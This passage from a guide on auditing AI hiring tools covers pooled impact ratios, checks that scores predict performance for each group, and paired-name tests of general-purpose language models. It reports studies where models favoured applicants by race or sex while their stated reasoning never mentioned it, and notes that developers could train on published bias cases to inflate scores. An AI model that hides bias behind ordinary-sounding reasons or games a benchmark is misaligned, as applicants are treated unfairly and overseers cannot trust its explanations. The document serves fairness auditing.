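| 7 | 0.35 | 18% | 0.72 | 0.02 |

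Halving the number of Black applicants selected lowers the combined ratio only from 0.79 to 0.72, partly because the simple calculation is flawed. It treats a ratio based on fewer selections as less precise, so it gives the worst results the least weight. A statistical model fitted directly to the counts also gives 0.79 in the first row, but about 0.67 in the last. An analyst should use such a model whenever either group has only a few selections.

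The last column checks whether the employer belongs with the others. It divides the difference between the two log ratios by √(0.0270 + the employer's squared standard error), then converts the result to a p-value. A low value means the employer's result would be surprising even after allowing for chance and the usual variation between employers. In that case, the employer shouldn't average its result with the vendor's, and should investigate its own applicants, settings and version of the tool. However, the check is weak. With 40 Black applicants, it would flag a conflict at the 5% level only if the tool had selected eight or fewer.

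The calculations above assume that employers' log ratios follow a bell curve, which makes ratios far from the average very rare. An analyst can instead use a curve with heavier tails, which pulls an employer's extreme result less strongly toward the average. The change makes little difference for an employer near the average, and justifying a particular curve requires data on many employers.

The vendor can test the procedure on its existing customers. For each one, it would calculate a combined ratio from the first six months of data and compare it with the customer's own ratio in the next six, allowing for chance variation in that later ratio. If the combined ratios don't predict later results better than the customers' own earlier ratios do, the vendor has no reason to recommend them. Even if they predict better on average, they could still be less accurate for an unusual employer. In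 the census test, SureMap made the estimates worse in two places, and the researchers could identify them only because they had the full data.

The simplest safeguard is to report the employer's own result and the combined result side by side, each with its interval and the assumed spread. The combined ratio is the better estimate if the employer resembles the vendor's other customers, but it does not replace a separate test of the employer's own data. An employer with a significant gap in its own data still has to explain that gap, even if the combined ratio looks good.

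## Checking that scores predict job performance for each group

A tool's scores may predict job performance for one group of applicants but not for another. Employers often explain a gap in selection rates by saying that the scores reflect how well people would do the job, so they have reason to check whether that is true for each group. Employers with no gap have the same reason to check. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and half of the women, but its scores predict job performance only for men. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet the tool will tend to pick the stronger men while choosing among the women no better than at random.

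American regulators give employers little reason to check whether scores predict job performance for each group. Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), an employer doesn't need a validity study if its selection procedure has no adverse impact.

### Comparing two lines

Personnel psychologists test for the problem with a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts job performance from the score. They include the person's group, and the product of score and group:

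performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

If group is coded 0 for men and 1 for women, the men's line has intercept a and slope b, and the women's has intercept a + c and slope b + d. The analyst tests whether c and d differ from zero. If both are zero, men and women with the same score perform equally well on average, which is a form of calibration by group.

Suppose supervisors rate employees from 1 to 5, and the men's line is 1 + 0.04 × score at two workplaces. The women's line differs between them:

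| Score | Men's average rating | Women, first workplace (c = 0.4, d = 0) | Women, second workplace (c = 1.5, d = −0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 75 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The first workplace has a difference in intercept. At every score, women perform better than men by the same amount, so the score underpredicts women's performance. With a cut-off of 60, the employer accepts men who would average 3.4 and rejects women with scores in the 50s who would do at least as well.

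At the second workplace the slopes differ, and an extra point of score predicts half as large an increase in performance for women as for men. Women with scores below 75 outperform men with the same score, while women with scores above 75 do worse than men with the same score. A cut-off of 60 therefore works against women, and a cut-off of 90 works in their favour.

American testing standards call either kind of difference predictive bias, whichever group benefits. USLegal's *Unfairness Of Selection Procedure Law and Legal Definition* reproduces the Guidelines' narrower definition, under which a selection procedure is unfair when one group typically gets lower scores without a matching difference in job performance. A tool could be fair under that definition and still predict women's performance poorly.

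### Whether a study from elsewhere will do

Most employers have too few staff to run this regression, so they depend on studies from other workplaces. In the 1960s many psychologists distrusted such studies because the correlation between a test and job performance varied so widely between workplaces. Schmidt and Hunter challenged that view in 1977. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) reports that Schmidt and Hunter later estimated that 72% of the variance between studies came from statistical artefacts. Sampling error made up 85% of that, or about 61% of the total.

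Small studies of the same test can give very different results by chance. If a test's true correlation with performance is 0.25 everywhere and each employer studies 70 people, 95% of the studies will produce correlations between 0.03 and 0.47. One employer would conclude that the test is useless and another that it is excellent. The average of many such studies is a better guide than any one employer's study.

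The argument is strongest for familiar types of test that many employers have studied. It is much weaker for a new tool with one or two studies, or for a vendor like pymetrics that usually trained a separate model for each client.

Section 1607.7 of the Guidelines lets an employer rely on a study by a vendor or another employer under three conditions:

- The study clearly shows that the procedure is valid.
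- Job analyses show that people in both jobs do substantially the same major tasks.
- The study tests fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant part of the borrowing employer's labour market.

The last condition doesn't apply if the study has no fairness test and the employer can't feasibly run one. The employer may then use the study until research elsewhere shows unfairness or its own test becomes feasible. A small employer could therefore rely for years on evidence that nobody has broken down by group. But an employer may not use a study from other workplaces at all if something about those workplaces is likely to have affected validity significantly.

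Section 1607.8 encourages employers to run validity studies together. Each participant can use the joint result without proving validity separately, unless its situation is likely to affect validity significantly. Under section 1607.9, a vendor's reputation, promotional material and customer testimonials never count as evidence of validity.

Even if the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, employers will still need evidence that their tools are job-related, and OPM has kept a similar requirement for federal hiring. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that in June the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping rules until June 2029. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the EEOC's agenda also includes a proposal to rescind those rules. However, an employer that stops keeping scores and performance records won't be able to check later whether its tool's scores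 predict job performance.

### Group differences at 176 colleges

Schmidt and Hunter estimated how well a test predicts performance overall, but differences in prediction between groups might still vary from place to place. Aguinis and colleagues tested this with records from 176 American colleges for 2006 to 2008. For each cohort of students, they predicted first-year grades from high-school grades and scores on the SAT admissions test, using the kind of regression described above.

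| Comparison | Average gap in college grades for students with typical scores (4-point scale) | Cohorts with a significant gap | Variance between cohorts left after removing artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | +0.15 | 81% | 19% |
| Black against White students | −0.19 | 62% | 29% |
| Hispanic against White students | −0.10 | 41% | 29% |

An earlier analysis of the same data found "minimal" differences in prediction. Aguinis and colleagues reply that this holds only for the average across colleges, which hides large differences at some of them. A merged impact ratio can mislead in the same way.

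The gap varies mostly in size. For Black and White students, its standard deviation across cohorts, after removing chance variation, was about 0.09 grade points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the true gap was between −0.28 and −0.10 in two-thirds of cohorts, and in the other direction in only about one in fifty. The difference in slopes was less consistent. On average, an extra grade point in high school went with 0.46 more points in college for White students and 0.32 for Black students, but in roughly one cohort in six, the slope for Black students was probably at least as steep as the slope for White students.

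The two sides draw different conclusions from similar numbers. Schmidt and Hunter left 28% of the variance unexplained, and for group differences Aguinis and colleagues left at most 34%. The remaining spread is also larger than a share of variance suggests, because 29% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation 54% as large as the original. An employer can therefore expect a good study from elsewhere to be a more reliable guide to the usual direction of a group difference than to its size at one workplace.

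The overprediction in the college data is also common in employment testing. *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems* describes decades of research in which cognitive tests mostly overpredicted the performance of Black and Hispanic people, which is not evidence of bias against them. The cause is less clear, but in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, Mbekeani and Koretz suggest that part of the gap in college grades may come from high schools whose students, of every race, do worse in college than predicted. Poor training at one branch of a company could have the same effect if new employees from one group were concentrated there.

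### What one employer can see

Suppose the employer in the running example hires a third of the people its tool moved forward, or about 25 White and 5 Black applicants. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' performance at the same score would be about one standard deviation of performance, so the employer could detect only a very large gap. Differences in slope are even harder to detect. If scores correlate with performance at 0.40 in one group and 0.20 in another, an employer needs about 325 hires from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

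The employer also sees performance only for the people it hired, who have a narrower range of scores than the applicants. If scores correlate at 0.40 with performance among all applicants and the employer hires the top fifth by score, the correlation among those hired will be only about 0.20. A weak correlation among employees is therefore poor evidence that a tool doesn't work.

Slopes and intercepts are safer to compare than correlations. As Aguinis and colleagues explain, people missing from the data don't bias them if scores and performance have a straight-line relationship and selection depended only on recorded information. Interviews often break the second condition. If interviewers hold Black candidates to a higher standard than White ones, the Black candidates they hire will tend to perform better than their scores suggest. The tool will then appear to underpredict Black employees'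 performance, even if its scores meant the same for both groups of applicants.

Biased performance ratings can distort this check. If supervisors rate Black employees 0.2 points too low, an accurate tool will appear to overpredict their performance, and a tool that underpredicts their true performance by 0.2 points will look fair. The EEOC guidelines ask employers to design rating forms and instructions with this risk in mind, and to keep selection scores from influencing the ratings. A supervisor who knows that an employee scored 95 may rate that person highly because of the score, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

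Output, error rates, lateness, absence and length of service depend less on a supervisor's opinion than performance ratings do. Under the Guidelines, an employer can use these measures without a full job analysis if it can show that they matter for the job. The measures can still be unfair, for instance if one group gets the shifts with the worst transport.

### Blind ratings of a sample of applicants

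Supervisors can also rate applicants, including those the tool rejected. The employer could take all 40 Black applicants and a random 40 of the White ones, remove names, scores and the tool's decisions, and ask two supervisors to judge independently whether each person could do the job. Suppose they settle on these results:

| Group | Rated | Judged capable | Capable but rejected by the tool | False negative rate |
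|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Black | 40 | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 28 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But the employer now has eight applications from Black candidates whom the tool rejected but supervisors would have considered. Reading them may reveal a common cause, such as a job title or qualification that the tool doesn't recognise.

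These ratings measure how promising an application looks, not how well the person would do the job. An application can also reveal someone's race or sex even with the name removed. If the two supervisors' separate ratings rarely agree, they are too unreliable to test the tool.

### A few ratings and many scores

A large employer or a vendor may have thousands of scores but be able to get outcomes or ratings, known as labels, for only a small sample. That sample alone can give a very poor estimate of the difference between groups. In a simulation by Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, 2020), a model identifies 95% of the positive cases in one group and 90% in another that makes up a fifth of the data. Estimating that five-point difference to within one point takes at least 96,000 labelled cases.

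Their method uses the unlabelled scores as well:

1. Use the labelled cases to estimate, separately for each group, the chance of a good outcome at each score. The groups share some information, as in partial pooling.
2. Apply those estimates to everyone without a label.
3. Add up the chances, together with the known outcomes, to estimate each group's error rates.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of a group's 100 applicants. If the estimated chance of being capable averages 70% among those selected and 20% among those rejected, there should be 28 capable people in the first group and 12 in the second. The tool would then reject 12 of the 40 capable applicants, a false negative rate of 30%. If the chance among rejected applicants were really 30%, the rate would be 39%, so it is important to have labels for some rejected applicants.

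Ji and colleagues tested the method on six datasets by hiding most of the outcomes and comparing their estimates with the full data. These are some of the average errors for one type of model, a small neural network:

| Data and groups | Gap estimated | Labels | Error using labels alone | Error using labels and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women and men | Accuracy | 10 | 19.7 points | 5.1 points |
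| Firefighters' promotion exams, by race | Accuracy | 10 | 23.5 points | 14.6 points |
| Income, women and men | True positive rate | 200 | 16.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Credit, women and men | True positive rate | 200 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |

The method did worse in the last row, where the test data had only 334 people, most of them labelled. The firefighters' exams are the closest of these datasets to hiring, but their test data had only 40 people, which left few unlabelled scores to learn from. Ji and colleagues also found that their intervals became too narrow as they added labels, probably because they had assumed the wrong shape for the relationship between scores and outcomes. An employer using the method should treat its intervals as too narrow.

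The labelled cases must come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Blind ratings of randomly chosen applicants meet this condition, but employees' performance reviews don't. In the running example, supervisors have already rated every Black applicant, so the method won't help for that group until more Black people apply.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes a newer method that also uses recorded information other than the score to estimate the missing outcomes. The improvement depends on how well that information predicts outcomes within each group. For example, if neither the scores nor the applications predict women's performance well, the employer will need performance data on more women.

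### Sharing a study with other employers

Some employers could reach a useful sample only by working together. If 33 employers each hired ten Black applicants a year into similar jobs, together they would have a sample of 330 after one year. They would need to use the same model and rating form, and record scores the same way. The vendor is well placed to organise this because it already holds the scores.

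As with impact ratios, the analyst should compare people within each workplace before combining the results, so that strict supervisors at some employers don't create a false difference between groups. The study should report the average differences in slope and intercept and how much those differences vary between employers. Each employer could then apply partial pooling to its own result.

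## Testing a general-purpose language model in the employer's own set-up

Some employers have no specialist vendor and use a general-purpose language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, to read applications. The model's developer has tested the model but not the hiring tool, which doesn't exist until the employer writes a prompt. The employer also supplies the job advert, the scoring scale, the cut-off and the applicants, so in effect it builds the tool itself.

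This makes the gap between evaluation and use wider than it is for a vendor's tool. A vendor's pooled ratio comes from job applicants, so an employer can reweight it or average it with its own figure. A developer's bias score usually isn't based on applicants, and no formula converts it into an impact ratio. When a vendor builds a product on a general-purpose model, it can test its own prompt, but each employer still adds its own adverts and usually its own cut-off.

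Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can prescribe one fair outcome for a model with so many uses. They instead set out what the model's provider and the organisation that deploys it should each do.

### What developers report about bias

In July 2023, Google and other leading developers promised the White House they would publish a report on each major new model. According to Fortune (2025), the reports were to discuss the model's effects on risks "such as fairness and bias". Developers now publish this information in documents called system cards or model cards.

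Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists three tests of bias and integrity: a test of political even-handedness, a test of election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Anthropic lists the same three in the card for another model.

BBQ is the closest of the three to hiring. It consists of short descriptions of people from different groups, each followed by a question. In some items the description doesn't contain the answer, and a fair model replies that it can't tell. If the question is whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, for example, a biased model picks the boy. But a job application contains a lot of information, and the model has to judge how good the application is. A model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still give slightly lower scores to applications with certain names.

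Documents from the other two large American developers are of limited help to an employer. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, opens with the model's cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI tested the older GPT-5 for political bias with 500 prompts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, but that test covered conversation, not the selection of applicants. The ethics and content safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the evaluation approach. An employer should therefore check that any bias result it relies on comes from the version it uses.

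*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a paper by Anthropic researchers, acknowledges that bias benchmarks have not always matched well with the harms a model might cause in the real world.

### Whether short tests predict realistic ones

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the model that looks least biased on short, artificial tests, which it calls "trick tests", is also the least biased in realistic use. One trick test asks which person a pronoun refers to in a sentence about two people, such as a physician and a secretary. Another gives the model an occupation followed by "is" and measures whether a male or a female word is more likely to come next.

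The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of a software user with that job, and a reading exercise for someone learning English. All the tests used the same 40 occupations and three measures of gender bias. The researchers ran them on three models from Meta's Llama 2 family and four from Google's PaLM family.

The middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of the three on every trick-test measure. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure, while a model picked at random would average three. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a realistic test of story-writing would be no better than a trick test for predicting how a model treats job applications.

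These are old models, and none of the tasks involved hiring. A newer paper, *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), compares ten bias tests on ten frontier models and reaches a similar conclusion. The tests detected bias but ranked the models differently. The rankings agreed more than chance would explain only for age, with a score of 0.32 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). That result was based on only seven models, and it was no longer significant under the exclusion rule that the researchers used elsewhere in the paper.

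The hiring test was the exception even on age. Its ranking of models had a correlation as low as −0.53 with another test's ranking, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. An employer that chose a model by its general bias score could end up with one that does worse than other models at screening applications.

### What happens when the prompt looks like a real one

A test about hiring can still mislead if its prompt is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview applicants, using 111 real CVs from the IT sector with the names changed to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the researchers averaged the results over the four.

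With a simple prompt, these instructions worked and the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows what happened to the gap between Black and White applicants' interview rates in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

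| Prompt | Form of answer | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black applicants |
| With details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With details about Meta, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% | Reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

For the last row, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. They found a similar pattern in four models whose weights are public. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the researchers added the details about Meta.

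Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted phrases such as "from all backgrounds" in Meta's description of its culture, so that wording doesn't seem to explain the direction. Gaps in this direction are still a problem, because federal law also protects White and male applicants.

An employer can't find this kind of gap by reading the model's explanations. In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signs of race or sex changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex, and the reasons given for both decisions on each CV sounded ordinary.

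Karvonen and Marks also tested a remedy that doesn't depend on the prompt. A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found the directions in those numbers that correspond to race and sex. They then shifted the numbers for every application to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5, but it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer could try this with an open-weight model it runs itself, but not with a commercial model it pays to access, because the method requires access to the model's internal workings.

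The study is a limited guide to hiring because the prompts typically had no detailed job description and the CVs came from one sector. But it shows that neither a good result with a simple prompt nor an instruction to be fair is enough to rely on.

### What the 2026 studies find

Some recent studies found little or no bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote fictitious profiles for about 6,000 real American vacancies and asked each model whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. For race, each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name. For sex, 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs. These are the results for five of them:

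| Model | Gap by race, in percentage points | Gap by sex, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 in favour of White names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 in favour of Black names* | None detected |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 in favour of Black names | 0.2 in favour of women* |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

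\* Not significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

Only the oldest model favoured White names or men. Among the newer models, the largest gap by race was 3.0 points in favour of Black names, in a small Llama model, and the largest gap by sex was 5.8 points in favour of women, in Claude 3 Haiku.

The result for GPT-5.4-mini is good evidence that a recent model can treat names evenly in at least one set-up. But the prompt contained only the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advert. It didn't describe the employer's culture or tell the model to be selective, and Karvonen and Marks found that these additions produced gaps. Most of the commercial models tested were also small, cheap versions, and the study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

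*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran also found no reliable differences when they tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. However, switching the model between rating and ranking applications affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

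A result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which appears to be the paper on the same study, reports that the hiring tests could reliably detect effects as small as about half a percentage point for yes-or-no decisions, 0.06 points for ratings and a quarter of a place for rankings. Large average gaps in those set-ups are therefore very unlikely. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a pilot test of AI agents in the same three fields, 4 of 34 results were significant after correction.

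Other studies found consistent gaps, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, varying the signs of sex and ethnicity but keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

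Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews, while all five models in Keita and colleagues' study estimated higher salaries for men. The studies used different models and prompts, so the contrast doesn't prove that one model would show both patterns, but it is a good reason to test the output the employer will use. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, also suggests that the gender a model favours may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

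An employer therefore can't infer the size or even the direction of a gap in its own tool from these studies. It can measure the gap with a paired-application test, which submits the same application twice with only a sign of group membership changed.

### An earlier test to copy

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a good design for such a test. The researchers obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. Each model received a job description, the CV and a transcript of the interview, then rated the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

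The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups. They replaced the applicant's name, titles and pronouns, and removed details such as mentions of a husband or wife. They also replaced the college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random so that it didn't indicate the applicant's group. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the applications. The models generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones.

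Gaebler and colleagues then varied the set-up for one model, GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt four times, left out the interviews, added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern was much the same each time. Context therefore doesn't always change a model's behaviour as much as it did for Karvonen and Marks, but an employer can find out how much its own set-up matters only by testing the model in it.

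### How to run the test

An employer can adapt this design in seven steps:

1. Fix the model version, prompt, settings and cut-off that the live tool will use.
2. Choose several real adverts, and use their full text.
3. Take past applications for those jobs, and remove names, contact details and other signs of the applicant's group.
4. Make two versions of each application, with names that suggest different groups.
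5. Run both versions through the tool exactly as it would run in use.
6. Repeat some or all of the runs.
7. Apply the real cut-off, and count the pairs in which only one version passes.

The redaction in step 3 takes the most work. A mention of a women's football team, for example, will contradict a male name. The employer should change such details in both versions or leave that application out. It should also check that the model can infer race and sex from the names, because otherwise a gap of zero is weak evidence of equal treatment. To check this, it can prompt the model in a separate run to state the applicant's likely race and sex. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, the answer matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

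Each group needs several names, because a single name can carry associations of its own. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely signals only one attribute. It may also suggest an applicant's age, income or religion. *AgentFairBench* does not interpret its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because those names also affect whether an applicant seems to be an immigrant. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 names per group. An employer can do the same and check that one or two names don't account for most of the gap.

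Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose its decision on an unchanged application differs between two runs 4% of the time. In 500 pairs, the two applications would then get different decisions about 20 times even if the names had no effect, with each group favoured in roughly ten. This noise makes a real gap harder to see, though it doesn't favour either group overall. Gao and colleagues reduced it by setting the models to give their most likely answer every time. An employer should do that only if its live tool uses the same setting.

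The real cut-off matters because a small change in score changes the outcome only for applicants close to it. If a name changes scores by 2 points out of 100 and the cut-off is 70, someone who scores 40 will be rejected either way. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) demonstrated this with census and criminal-justice data. The share of a score that came from protected characteristics was worse than chance at identifying the decisions those characteristics had changed, because it did not account for how close each person was to the cut-off.

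If the tool ranks applicants instead of scoring them, the employer should place each version of an application in turn among the same set of other applications and check whether it reaches the shortlist. The employer should also vary the order in which the model receives the applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, being first in the list changed an application's rank by about a tenth of a place on average, which is small, but many of the effects of names are also small.

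### A worked example

Suppose the employer tests 500 applications, each with a White-sounding name in one version and a Black-sounding name in the other. The tool makes the same decision on both versions in 456 pairs. In 30 pairs it selects only the version with the White name, and in 14 only the one with the Black name. The gap in selection rates is

(30 − 14) ÷ 500 = 3.2 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain it. The test uses only the 44 pairs that split, which should divide about equally if names make no difference:

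(30 − 14)² ÷ (30 + 14) = 256 ÷ 44 = 5.8

Chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 1.6% of the time, or 2.4% with the more cautious version of the test that Gao and colleagues used. The gap is significant at the 5% level with either version. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 5.8 points, so the effect of the names could be trivial or quite serious.

As with real selection rates, the same gap lowers the impact ratio more when the cut-off is strict. If the tool selects 50% of the White-named versions, the ratio is 0.94. If it selects 10% of them, the ratio is 0.68, so changing the name alone makes the tool fail the four-fifths rule.

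Pairing makes the test far more sensitive than a comparison of real applicants because it removes the noise from the many other differences between them. If 500 White and 500 Black real applicants had selection rates of 50% and 46.8%, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time.

The employer can also use applications from people of any group, so having few applicants from one group no longer limits the sample. The employer in the running example has only 40 Black applicants, but it could test both versions of all 190 applications. If the share of split pairs is the same as in the example, a test needs about 670 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.2 points, and about 6,900 for a gap of 1 point.

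An employer can reach those numbers by giving each application several pairs of names or by submitting it for several jobs. But McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and pairs made from the same application are not. If the employer makes 500 pairs from 50 applications, it should calculate the average gap for each application and test whether those 50 averages differ from zero. Gao and colleagues did the equivalent for vacancies because they had used each one four times. Extra pairs can't make up for a narrow set of applications. A test on 50 CVs from recent graduates won't show how the tool treats names on the CVs of experienced managers.

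### What the test misses

A paired test measures only the effect of the signs the employer changed. In the earlier return-to-work example, the impact ratio was 0.74, but a paired test would have found no gap because the whole difference came from career breaks.

Gaebler and colleagues found something similar with real applications. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex, the model's impact ratios changed relatively little. Some of the remaining differences may have reflected real differences in qualifications. But a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex fairly accurately from the redacted text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites another study in which nine open-weight models recovered such information from de-identified CVs.

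A CV's wording can affect a model's output, as well as the name on it. Keita and colleagues used adjectives such as "decisive" in some of their male versions and "empathetic" in some of their female ones, and also described leadership differently. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. A test that changed only the names would have missed much of the gap. An employer that suspects a problem with wording can test it the same way, using two descriptions of the same achievement.

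The college on a CV can have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university or a mostly White one. The models they tested favoured applicants linked to the historically Black universities. Colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when they neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

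An employer can also introduce bias by training a model further on its own recruiters' past scores. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a tool trained on scores that favour men can learn to detect gender from a short biography and reproduce the bias. Removing names from the training data might not prevent this.

The employer therefore still needs real selection rates, tested as described earlier. Comparing them with the results of a paired test helps it find the cause of a gap. If its real selection rates differ by 15 points, as in the running example, and a paired test of the same tool finds a gap of 3.2 points, names would explain about a fifth of the difference. The rest would have to come from qualifications, career histories, wording or chance. If the paired gap were close to 15 points, the employer would have strong grounds to stop using the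 tool, whatever its applicants' qualifications.

### What developers could report

A developer can't test every employer's set-up, but it could show how much its results vary across realistic ones. Like a vendor's merged ratio, an average over many combinations of job, prompt and cut-off can hide large gaps in some of them.

For each pair of groups, the developer could publish the median gap, the range containing the middle half of the gaps, and the largest gaps in each direction. It should also estimate how much of the spread would arise by chance, because the largest of many gaps will look bad even for a fair model. Separate results for yes-or-no decisions, scores and rankings would help employers find the figures closest to their own use.

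Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* that a model can be tested in hundreds of settings. They used GPT-5.4 to write everyday decisions, then had the model make each decision in the role of people from different groups. They found 506 situations in which the model's choices differed significantly between groups, and re-ran 306 of them on two other models. They published all the cases and the code that generated them.

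They were looking for examples of bias, so they discarded situations with small gaps and tried again up to three times. The 506 cases therefore can't show how common bias is. A developer using this method to report the spread would need to choose its settings before seeing the results, and publish the results for every setting.

Publishing the test materials would let an employer replace the sample adverts with its own and repeat the test. But developers could then train their models on the published cases, deliberately or not, and get good scores that don't carry over to new cases. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the code and most of the cases, and giving an unpublished set to an independent tester.

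### The case for common benchmarks

Shared benchmarks such as BBQ are cheap to run and let everyone see whether a model has improved since the last version. If each developer chose its own realistic settings, it could pick those in which its model does well, and nobody could compare the results. Gao and colleagues could show that the direction of the gaps had changed since 2023 only because they gave all 14 models the same prompt.

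Benchmarks can also catch glaring faults. A model that readily assumes a boy is better at maths than a girl is a poor choice for screening applications, and an employer would want to know that before running weeks of its own tests. The evidence on frontier models supports this use, since the ten tests generally detected bias even though they differed in which models they ranked worst.

The same disagreement weakens the argument for using benchmarks to choose between models. A shared test compares models fairly on that test, but they may rank differently in hiring. An employer can reasonably reject a model because of a very bad benchmark score, but a good score isn't enough reason to approve one, and a slightly better score doesn't show that a model will treat the employer's applicants more fairly.

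Developers could keep most of the advantages by agreeing on a shared set of realistic hiring tests, with many jobs, prompts and cut-offs, and reporting the full spread of results alongside BBQ scores. This would take more work than a single benchmark, but far less than leaving thousands of employers to discover the same fault separately.

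## Deciding what to do and when to test again

An employer usually has to decide whether to keep using a tool before the evidence is clear. The employer's own results may agree with the vendor's, contradict them, or be too uncertain to show either. The employer should write down how it will respond to each outcome before it sees the figures, so that it doesn't change the rules after a disappointing result.

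### Three possible results

| Result | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a good vendor result | No significant gap in the employer's data, and the whole interval for the combined ratio is above 0.80 | Use the tool, and test again on a fixed schedule |
| Contradicts it | A significant gap in the employer's data with a ratio below 0.80, or a ratio too low to fit the usual variation between employers | Stop using the tool for the affected positions or change how it is used, and look for the cause |
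| Cannot tell | Anything else | Have people review rejected applicants, limit the tool to some positions, or both, while gathering more data |

The employer in the running example can't tell. Its gap is not statistically significant, its ratio fits the usual variation between employers, and at a spread of 0.15 the interval for the combined ratio runs from 0.61 to 1.03. The first row could not have applied with this vendor, because the interval for the vendor's own ratio starts at 0.74.

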